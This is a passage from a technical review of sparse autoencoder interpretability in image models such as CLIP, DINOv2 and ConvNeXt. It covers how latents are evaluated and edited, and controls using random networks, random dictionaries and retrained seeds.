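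Ro and colleagues' Contextual Dependency Score measures the jump. It is the least distance that activation has to move to turn one of the latent's two activation maps into the other, divided by the diagonal of the area the maps share and averaged over five top-activating images. In the smallest CLIP model they tested, the shared area is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. A latent whose whole response moves by three patches scores 0.16, just above their boundary of 0.14 for that model. They set the boundaries to separate the main peak of low scores from the peaks above it.

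In the three CLIP models, between 15% and 32% of the latents were classed as unstable. These latents were most active on a few patch tokens with unusually large values, which earlier research had linked to information about the whole image. Their activation maps were diffuse, so a heat map of such a latent is a poor guide to where in the image the evidence lies. For some of these latents, the top-activating images had little in common.

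Ro and colleagues also subtracted each group of latents from the patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on what remained. In the smallest model, removing the stable latents cut a standard score for labelling image regions from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the unstable ones gave 26.0. The results for whole-image classification were less regular, as removing the stable latents lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% in the smallest model but raised it from 80.7% to 82.9% in the highest-resolution model. Because each classifier was newly trained, the tests measure what information the tokens contain, which CLIP may not use in the same way.

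Location is a problem in convolutional networks too. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) fine-tuned the image classifier ConvNeXt-Tiny to tell 70 families of aircraft apart, with 92.2% accuracy. He trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the network's last feature layer, a 7 × 7 grid, and it explained 99.8% of the variance on test images. He inspected the 100 latents with the strongest top activations and picked eight that looked interpretable and covered different parts of an aircraft.

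Even these hand-picked latents often mixed several concepts, despite the near-perfect reconstruction. One responded mainly to the fairings under the wing that cover the flap mechanism, but also to various parts of the fuselage. Another fired on rear landing gear and sometimes on the engine region, and only on the Boeing 737. It could be a landing-gear detector that is limited to one aircraft, or a 737 detector that fires near the wheels. Each of the 49 positions in an image can cover several parts of the aircraft, so we cannot tell which from where the latent fires.

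### Weak activations and unused latents

A latent's top-activating images are a small and unrepresentative sample of the images it activates on. In an SAE with 3,072 latents and 20 active per image, the average latent activates on about 0.65% of images, or roughly 8,300 of ImageNet's training photographs. The grids in the user study showed 16 of them. Sharma looked at 50 patches per latent from a test set of about 49,000. MS includes weaker activations but gives them little weight. A pair of images that both activate the latent at a tenth of its maximum counts a hundredth as much as a pair at the maximum.

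A latent's weaker activating images often share a theme less clearly than its strongest ones. Jacquier and colleagues compared the ten strongest, ten middle and ten weakest activating images of individual latents. In their examples from an ordinary TopK SAE, the shared theme faded as activation weakened, while with the penalty on discarded activations it lasted down to the weakest images. Their purity figures are consistent with this. For the ordinary SAE on the transformer trained on labels, the main class accounted for 42% of an average latent's total activation but only 24% of the images that activated it. A name based on the strongest images would be wrong for many of the others, and the decoder adds the latent's dictionary vector to the reconstruction for those images too.

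A latent with an accurate name may also have no effect on the model's answer. For an SAE on CLIP's final embedding, this follows from the way CLIP classifies. Let t be the text embedding of a class. The score that the reconstructed embedding receives for this class is, up to a scale factor shared by all classes,

x̂ · t = b · t + z₁(d₁ · t) + z₂(d₂ · t) + … + zₘ(dₘ · t)

Each latent adds to a class's score its activation multiplied by the dot product of its dictionary vector with the class's text embedding. A latent that fires on every watermarked photograph and nothing else, for example, could have a dictionary vector whose dot product is the same for every class. It would then change every score by the same amount and have no effect on which class scores highest. Its top-activating images would still look as convincing as those of a latent that determines the prediction.

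## Changing features inside image models

Since coherent top-activating images may not establish that a latent influences the model, as Sharma notes, researchers also change latents inside the network. With an SAE attached to one layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on an image up to that layer and take the activation vector x.
2. Encode x into latents z and decode them into the reconstruction x̂.
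3. Replace one latent zᵢ with a new value v. A value of zero suppresses the latent, which researchers call ablation, and a large value amplifies it.
4. Decode the changed code, and either add back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂, or leave it out.
5. Put the result in place of x, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of the unchanged network.

In a vision transformer, researchers can do this for every patch token or only for a few.

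If they add back the error, everything except the changed latent cancels, and the new activation vector is

x′ = x + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

The edit moves the activation x along one dictionary vector, and the SAE supplies only the direction and the distance. If researchers leave out the SAE's error term, they edit the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, so the network also loses everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They then need to compare the result with a network running on the unedited reconstruction, or they will count damage from the reconstruction as an effect of the latent.

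### Why the error matters

In the toy example from the first section, x is (0.8, 0.6), and the only active latent has a value of 0.96 and a dictionary vector of (0.6, 0.8). Suppressing that latent without adding back the error sends (0, 0) to the later layers. With the error added back, they receive (0.224, −0.168). If the first axis stood for "beard" and the second for "eyeglasses", the beard value would shrink by almost three quarters and the eyeglasses value would drop to a negative number, which the later layers may never have received in training.

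Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can seriously degrade the model even if no features are changed, and the variance explained is a poor predictor of how much. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs throughout a 12-layer CLIP model. Two of their SAEs, attached to the feed-forward blocks of neighbouring layers, each explained 81.7% of the variance, but replacing the activations with the reconstructions raised CLIP's loss by 1.11 in one layer and by 0.13 in the other.

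Their figures for TopK SAEs are less informative. In every layer listed, the loss is 6.762 with either the original activations or the SAE's reconstruction. It rises only to 6.908 when zeros replace the activations, which is the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes (the natural logarithm of 1,000). This version of the loss therefore barely distinguishes a working CLIP from one with zeroed activations, probably because the calculation omits the factor of about 100 by which CLIP multiplies its similarities.

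Adding back the error avoids this damage but can hide a real effect. The error may contain part of the concept the researcher wanted to remove, so the output may stay the same even though the model uses that concept.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6,600 SAE features across all layers and used such features to replace the transformer's own computations. They found a progression from simple patterns to high-level meanings, and specialised features for curves and image positions. This replacement is much more extensive than editing one latent, so the accuracy of the approximation matters even more.

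### Predicting the effect before making the change

In 2025, a group at Ohio State University built the procedure into an interactive tool for testing explanations. A user selects part of a picture, views the images that most strongly activate the latents active there, and guesses what one of those latents represents. The user then suppresses that latent and checks whether the model's prediction changes as it should if the guess is right.

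The group trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on patch tokens from layer 11 of a CLIP model. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final layer that recognised 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. The most active latent on a blue jay's wing seemed to represent blue feathers. When the group suppressed it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing one for a black necklace pattern changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

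These tests are more demanding than checking whether the output changes at all, because each guess about a feature's meaning implies what the new answer should lack. But any disturbance strong enough to change a classifier's first choice would be expected to produce a similar species. To test this, one could subtract random vectors of the same length from the blue jay's patch tokens and count how often the classifier answers "nutcracker". The group presents its results as qualitative demonstrations, found by manual exploration, and gives no success rate for the edits.

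The group used image segmentation, in which a model labels every region of a picture, to check for side effects. They trained a linear classifier to assign DINOv2's patch tokens to 151 categories. It scored 35.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, which the group describes as below the state of the art but good enough for the test. They then suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch, not only the sandy ones. The classifier relabeled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed. In other pictures, the labels for a painting and a toilet disappeared in the same way, and suppressing a "car" latent also removed the label for a van.

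Suppressing a latent has no direct effect on patches where it is inactive, so part of this selectivity follows directly from sparsity. The result still shows that the latent activates in the right places and that the classifier relies on its direction. *Module contrib.semseg*, the documentation for the group's code, describes a way to test this without hand-picked examples. The software automatically chooses dictionary vectors for each category, suppresses them, and records that category's scores before and after.

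The group also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 represent, using only top-activating images. One CLIP latent fired on photographs of car crashes, on crashed planes and on cartoons of accidents. In DINOv2, the same pictures activated several latents for visual details such as crumpled metal, and the group found no single latent for accidents. Another CLIP latent fired on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not on the Belgian flag, which looks similar to the German one. The group suggests that CLIP learned such abstractions from captions, which were not part of DINOv2's training. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their training images, and an SAE may fail to isolate a concept that the model does represent.

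### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues measured the effects of this kind of suppression and compared it with suppressing neurons and random latents. They used pretrained SAEs from Prisma, an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, each with 49,152 latents. They looked for tasks in which CLIP relies on the wrong cue. In CelebA, CLIP has to tell men from women, and hair colour can mislead it because blond celebrities are mostly women. In Waterbirds, it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the land or water background often doesn't match the bird's habitat.

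To find latents for blond hair, the researchers selected those whose average activation was higher on blond people than on others by at least some threshold, which they chose using validation images. In the strict version, they chose the threshold to improve both overall accuracy and accuracy on the group that CLIP handled worst. In the relaxed version, they prioritized the worst group and let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4%. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set across all layers and SAEs.

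| What the researchers suppressed | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| random latents | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| selected latents | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The best layers for CelebA were 7 and 8 under the strict rule and 9 under the relaxed one. The best layers for Waterbirds were earlier, at 2 and 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to separate early in the network, before they mix with other features, and local features such as hair later.

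The gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs. If that is the group's size, the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% means six more photographs classified correctly, and this is the best result from 12 layers and five types of SAE. The improvement under the relaxed rule would be 16 photographs. In Waterbirds, even the relaxed rule's result of 36.6% is below the 50% that guessing would give, so CLIP was still relying heavily on the background.

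The CelebA result is better evidence that suppressing latents for blondness reduces errors than of how much it reduces them. Suppression helped in nearly every layer, which suggests that CLIP's gender predictions depend on these latents, because suppressing a cue that didn't affect those predictions would not have corrected the errors.

The random latents are a weak control, though. In a TopK SAE with 64 active latents out of 49,152, a random latent is active on about one token in 770. Suppressing it usually removes nothing, so accuracy predictably stays exactly at the baseline in most layers. This control shows that the choice of latents matters, but not whether moving activations along a dictionary vector does more than moving them equally far along another direction. The neurons are also a weak comparison because they are often polysemantic. A stronger comparison, which Joseph and colleagues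 did not try, would be a "blond" direction computed from the same labels without an SAE, as Plesh and colleagues did for smiles.

They used a similar method against typographic attacks, which mislead CLIP by adding a written word, such as "tiger", to a picture of something else. In the last layer, they selected latents that fired more strongly on pictures with added text, then added latents with similar dictionary vectors, for a total of 495. Suppressing these raised accuracy on three test sets from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The best earlier defence, which trains an extra token to place before the class name in CLIP's text prompt, reached 73%, 66% and 83%. The SAE method did better only on the second set, by one point, but using both together gave 88% on the third. The researchers report no results for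 random latents or neurons on this task.

### How many latents can steer the output

Amplifying a latent answers a different question from suppressing it. Joseph and colleagues set a latent to a high value on all patches and measured how CLIP redistributed probability over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. If P(w) is the probability of word w before the change and P′(w) the probability after it, the latent's steerability is

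S = the average over images of Σ (P′(w) − P(w))²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the probability starts out thinly spread. If all of it moves to one word, S is close to 1. If it moves evenly to four words, S is about 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The researchers called a latent steerable if S exceeded 0.10, which an even split achieves with fewer than ten words.

In CLIP's last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents tested (11%) were steerable. The reported share across CLIP's deeper layers was 10–15%. About 100 latents in the last layer moved all the probability to a single word, including a "dragon" latent, while an "apache" latent spread it over words related to helicopters. The measure of steerability ignores whether the promoted words are related in meaning, so a latent that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two kinds of tree.

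Joseph and colleagues also report that latents reach more than ten times as many words as neurons do. They sampled a quarter of each from the last layer, and the 12,288 latents reached about 550 words while the 192 neurons reached about 50. That is about one word for every 22 latents and one for every four neurons. The proportion of steerable units was similar for both, so the advantage comes from having many more directions. A large set of random directions might also reach many words, but the researchers compared latents only with neurons.

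The size of the intervention is another reason not to treat steerability as evidence that CLIP uses a latent. The researchers set each latent to 150 because larger values made no further difference. Only a normalisation and a linear projection follow the last layer, so when the dictionary vector is large enough to outweigh the rest of the activation, every picture gets nearly the same embedding and CLIP picks the words closest to it. This shows which words CLIP's final step associates with the direction, but the latent might never activate strongly enough on a real photograph to affect the answer. The researchers also mention that such values may lie too far outside the normal range.

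### Reading a concept and writing it

A latent's encoder direction e and dictionary vector d are identical in the toy example, but in most SAEs they can differ. If a latent fires with strength a, subtracting a·d from the activation lowers the latent's value to a(1 − e·d). With e·d = 0.6, the latent would keep 40% of its original value.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore edited along encoder directions. They wanted to stop gender from skewing image searches with CLIP. Their method, Select and Project, starts from CLIP embeddings of faces with gender labels and picks the 16 latents whose raw encoder outputs differ most between men and women. A linear classifier then learns to predict gender from these 16 outputs. Adding up the 16 encoder directions, each multiplied by its weight in the classifier, gives a single axis u, and the method removes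 it from every embedding:

x′ = x − u(u·x)/(u·u)

To measure bias, the researchers used KL divergence to compare the gender balance of the top 500 search results with that of the whole dataset. If the dataset were half women and the results were 70% women, the divergence would be about 0.08. The researchers also checked how well the embeddings could still separate hair colours in the group where this worked worst, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

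| Treatment of CelebA embeddings | KL divergence (lower is better) | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| suppressing latents that a linear classifier picked | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| suppressing latents that differ most by gender | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| removing a linear classifier's direction, without an SAE | 0.146 | 0.754 |
| Select and Project | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The paper's headline claim is a 3.2-fold improvement over conventional use of an SAE. That factor compares a bias of 0.079 with Select and Project to 0.260 with conventional suppression, which more than doubled the original bias and had a wide confidence interval of ±0.154. With better-chosen latents, conventional suppression reduced the bias more than Select and Project did, but it removed almost all the information about hair colour. The two methods were closer on FairFace, a set of faces balanced by demographic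 group. Searches there for stereotypes such as "burglar" had a divergence of 0.130 without treatment, 0.057 with conventional suppression and 0.048 with Select and Project.

The comparison with a direction learned without an SAE is more useful, though it covers only CelebA. Select and Project cut the divergence by almost half compared with that direction. Both methods remove a single direction learned from gender labels, but Select and Project can build its direction only from 16 encoder directions. Bărbălau and colleagues think this stops the classifier from exploiting accidental correlations. They may be right, but any restriction to 16 dimensions might have a similar effect. They could have tested this with 16 random latents or with the 16 main directions of variation in the data.

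These results show more about whether the edits are useful than about how the model works. The edits are made to CLIP's final embedding, so there are no later layers in which to test how the model uses the latent. The same would be true of edits to a face template.

### Making the change permanent

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses an SAE to edit a classifier's weights, so the SAE is no longer needed once the edit is complete. He trained one on the last pooled activations of ResNet-18, which he had fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, he looked for the latent with the strongest average activation. To suppress latent l, he rescales the weight that connects coordinate j of the activation to class i:

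w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here cⱼ is the jth number in the latent's dictionary vector and α sets the strength. To enhance the latent, he changes the minus sign to a plus.

Suppressing the main "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other classes almost unchanged. Flovik found similar control in a vision transformer, and somewhat larger side effects on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. He compared his method with ordinary suppression through an SAE and with ROME, a technique for editing single facts in language models, which he adapted to images. Both performed about as well as his method, so the advantage he claims is that his edit is permanent and comes with diagnostics.

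Disabling one class is an easy test, because lowering that class's offset in the final layer would do it without an SAE. Changing a latent that several classes share is more informative. Flovik found one that fired on tower-like shapes, including church towers and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which suggests that the model also uses other features to recognise churches. Suppressing the latent also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and enhancing it had the opposite effect.

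Because the formula uses |cⱼ|, the edit ignores the signs in the dictionary vector. In the toy dictionary, suppressing (1, 0) would change the weights in the same way as suppressing (−1, 0), even though the two vectors point in opposite directions. The method reduces every coordinate in which the latent is strong, including what other latents contribute there. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about a particular direction than results from subtracting the dictionary vector would be.

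Flovik also estimates how much a prediction relies on a latent by calculating the α at which the class's score, excluding its offset, falls to zero. For small edits, this threshold is approximately the original score, again without the offset, divided by the sum of its coordinate contributions after each is multiplied by |cⱼ|. If two coordinates contribute 6 and 2 to the score, with |cⱼ| of 0.8 and 0.1, the estimate is 8 / (4.8 + 0.2) = 1.6. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 1.25 and the second at α = 10, so the true threshold is 10. Flovik treats the estimate as a lower bound and also computes the threshold numerically.

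### Keeping fine-tuning within the dictionary

An SAE can also restrict how a model changes during training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but often less accurate on unusual images, such as sketches. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) began by using an SAE trained on the original model to measure how far fine-tuning moves CLIP's embeddings.

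| Model | Similarity to original embeddings | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Latents in common with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| fine-tuning with a penalty on moving embeddings | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |

Morelli and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts, but the table does not quite show this. After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE reconstructs the embeddings worse than always guessing their average would, so its latents no longer reliably show what the embeddings contain. A concept could remain in the embeddings along a direction that the old dictionary lacks.

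The SAE-FT method adds two penalties to fine-tuning. Let r be the original embedding of a picture, s its latents, D the decoder matrix, and Δ the change since fine-tuning began. The first penalty, ‖Δr − DΔs‖², is the squared change in the SAE's reconstruction error, so it discourages changes that the latents cannot express. The second penalises latents that are active now but were inactive on the same picture in the original model. Since a TopK SAE always has k active latents, this pushes the model to keep the same latents active and adjust their strengths. To recognise a fire truck, for example, it might give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint", which other vehicles share.

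Morelli and colleagues report that SAE-FT matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its harder variants. They acknowledge that the simple penalty in the last row of the table, which needs no SAE, recovers most of the robustness. The SAE adds control over which latents change. Better accuracy under this constraint would make the dictionary useful for guiding training, but it would not show that CLIP relied on any particular latent before fine-tuning.

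### What makes a latent fire

All these edits start at the latent and follow its effects towards the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) instead trace a latent's activation back to the image patches that drive it. They use attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the activation.

In CLIP, the patches selected by Han and colleagues' method were often different from the ones where the latent fired. One latent appeared to respond to open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so they describe it as a "roaring face" feature. When they inserted patches and measured the latent's response, the selected patches restored or suppressed the activation better than those with the highest activations. Someone who suppressed this latent to test whether CLIP relies on open mouths would have removed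 a response to a whole facial expression.

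## Comparisons with random networks, random dictionaries and repeated training

Calling a latent a "roaring face" detector suggests that CLIP learned to recognise roaring faces. But the theme in a latent's images could also come from regularities in the photographs, from a lucky draw among tens of thousands of latents, or from the random numbers that the SAE started with. Researchers have a separate control for each of these possibilities:

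- Random network: they randomise the weights of the network under study and train an SAE on its activations. If the latents score as well as before, a high score is no evidence that the network learned the features.
- Random dictionary: they keep the trained network but hold some or all of the SAE's own weights at random values. If the score survives, it does not depend on what the SAE would have learned.
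- Repeated training: they train the same SAE again from another seed, the number that determines its initial weights. A latent that does not reappear is partly a product of the first seed.

A latent can pass all three checks and still have no effect on the network's output, so these controls do not replace interventions.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the random-network control on language models only. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 at layers throughout each model. They compared the trained models with four altered versions:

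- a model with every weight replaced by noise that has the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
- the same, except that the vectors representing individual tokens keep their trained values
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of each token's own vector every time the token occurs

As in the test by Cunningham and colleagues, a language model described each latent from sample texts. It then used only that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the latent. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

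In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with fresh random vectors scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier result on a one-layer model.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives every occurrence of a word a similar activation vector. An SAE can then devote a latent to that word, and a description such as "the word Tuesday" predicts the latent's activity almost perfectly. Fresh random vectors break this link, which would explain why only that version failed. Heap and colleagues also offer two more general hypotheses. Either the input already contains many sparse features in superposition and a random network preserves them, or a random network amplifies or even creates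 such structure. They use toy models to show that both are plausible but do not decide between them.

The latents in the trained and randomised models did differ in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not grow, so many latents responded to only one word or a few. Such latents can still get high automatic scores, because the score does not measure abstraction and a detector for a single word is easy to describe.

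A stricter criterion can separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of language models, without an SAE, and requires them to be coherent in meaning. In randomised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the required score of 0.75, but 11 did in a randomised Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search of the three random models found one feature, which fired on "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

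A similar effect seems likely in vision models, although image patches, unlike words, do not repeat exactly. An untrained vision transformer would still give two patches of blue sky similar vectors, so an SAE could find a "blue sky" latent in it. Latents for colours and simple textures are therefore weak evidence of learning. The CLIP latent that fires on both photographs of car crashes and cartoons of accidents is stronger evidence, because those pictures have little in common pixel by pixel.

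### SAEs with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and sparsity.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The TopK SAE matched 99.9%, so the features could be found. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If real activations behave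 similarly, an SAE trained on face photographs could reconstruct the activations well but have no latent for a rare feature such as an eyepatch.

Nobody has a list of the true features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the second, each dictionary vector can change, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at least 0.8. In the third, the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only each latent's activation threshold and what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

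| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing measures how well a single latent, selected using labelled examples, can classify texts, for example by sentiment or programming language. Causal editing copies some latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving other facts.

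Freezing the decoder halves the variance explained but reduces the probing score by only 0.052, partly because probing depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder in this version is fully trained. The version with a frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison, and it still scores 0.638. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance. The same applies when searching a large vision SAE for the latent that best matches "eyeglasses".

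The claim in the paper's abstract that the handicapped versions match fully trained SAEs is too strong. It is based on comparing the trained SAE with whichever version did best on each measure, and no single version matched it on all of them. The scales also make some gaps look small. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, so the frozen-decoder version keeps about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. On causal editing, an edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the wanted change but would leave other facts alone. Measured from that baseline, the frozen-decoder version keeps little more than a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage.

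At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing. One failed SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, so near-ties at these layers are not informative. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons does not show that the SAEs were equally good.

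The version with a partly restricted decoder also leaves ample room for learning, so it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting vector is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a dictionary vector can be useful without matching the feature exactly. It can consist of 0.8 times its random starting vector plus 0.6 times the feature's direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the result has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, compared with a typical 0.02 for unrelated directions.

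Automatic descriptions were almost as accurate for this partly restricted version (0.88) as for the trained SAE (0.90). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance, so random firing patterns made most latents harder to describe. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train these versions and report the gap on each measure.

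Their test on images was much smaller. They compared the pretrained Prisma SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with SAEs of the same size with entirely random weights. They picked latents from each that fired on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, then displayed ImageNet pictures at four levels of activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were still ambiguous, so the trained SAEs were not always clearly different from the random ones.

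This comparison was judged by eye, without blind ratings or counts, so it doesn't measure how often trained latents are better. It does show why a grid of similar pictures is weak evidence. Even a random direction in CLIP's activation space gives similar values to images that CLIP represents similarly, so the images with the highest values may look alike.

For vision, Klotz and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained SAEs is firmer evidence. Training clearly improved how well groups of latents matched labelled objects, but it hardly changed the average MonoSemanticity score.

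*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares trained SAEs for DINOv2 and SigLIP with random-decoder controls, which have learned encoders but random dictionary vectors. The trained SAEs reconstructed every layer better with fewer active latents, so any difference in the effect of suppressing a latent could come from reconstruction accuracy, sparsity or the dictionary directions. Sparsity also varied a lot among the trained SAEs, with 552 latents active per token at DINOv2's layer 6 and 76 at layer 11 in an SAE half as wide.

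### Training the same SAE again

If an SAE recovered the network's own features, a second training run should find the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the seed, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by dictionary vector both paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

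Two training runs of an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two runs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

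Latents without a counterpart in the other SAE were often interpretable. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91. Its nearest partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE as one useful way to divide the activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

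A latent that does not reappear when an SAE is retrained is not necessarily noise. Suppose a network represents the orientation of a curve as a position in a plane. One SAE could use three dictionary vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another could use vectors at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both could reconstruct every point in the plane exactly with at most two latents. But each vector's nearest counterpart in the other SAE would be 60° away, with a cosine of 0.5, so no latent would count as shared.

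Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a dictionary vector whose cosine similarity with that latent's vector was at least 0.7. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several types of SAE by this measure.

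| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK trained for several values of k | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The older ReLU design was the most reproducible and the least accurate. But JumpReLU was nearly as accurate as TopK with about a third as many unstable latents, so the trade-off is not strict. Longer training helped, but in the main TopK setting the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

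Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments and punctuation, and stable ones to phrases and broader meanings.

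As a group, the unstable latents occupied similar regions of the activation space in every run. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. An artificial example with 100 known features produced the same pattern. The 20 features that shared a plane reappeared as individual latents only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost always. In GPT-2, however, the shared region is so large that one can infer little about any one latent from it. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, is about 60% of the layer's width. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the artificial example shows one way instability can arise but does not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

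Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to argue that researchers should not assume single features are the right unit of explanation. A group of latents that spans the same region in every run may be a better unit.

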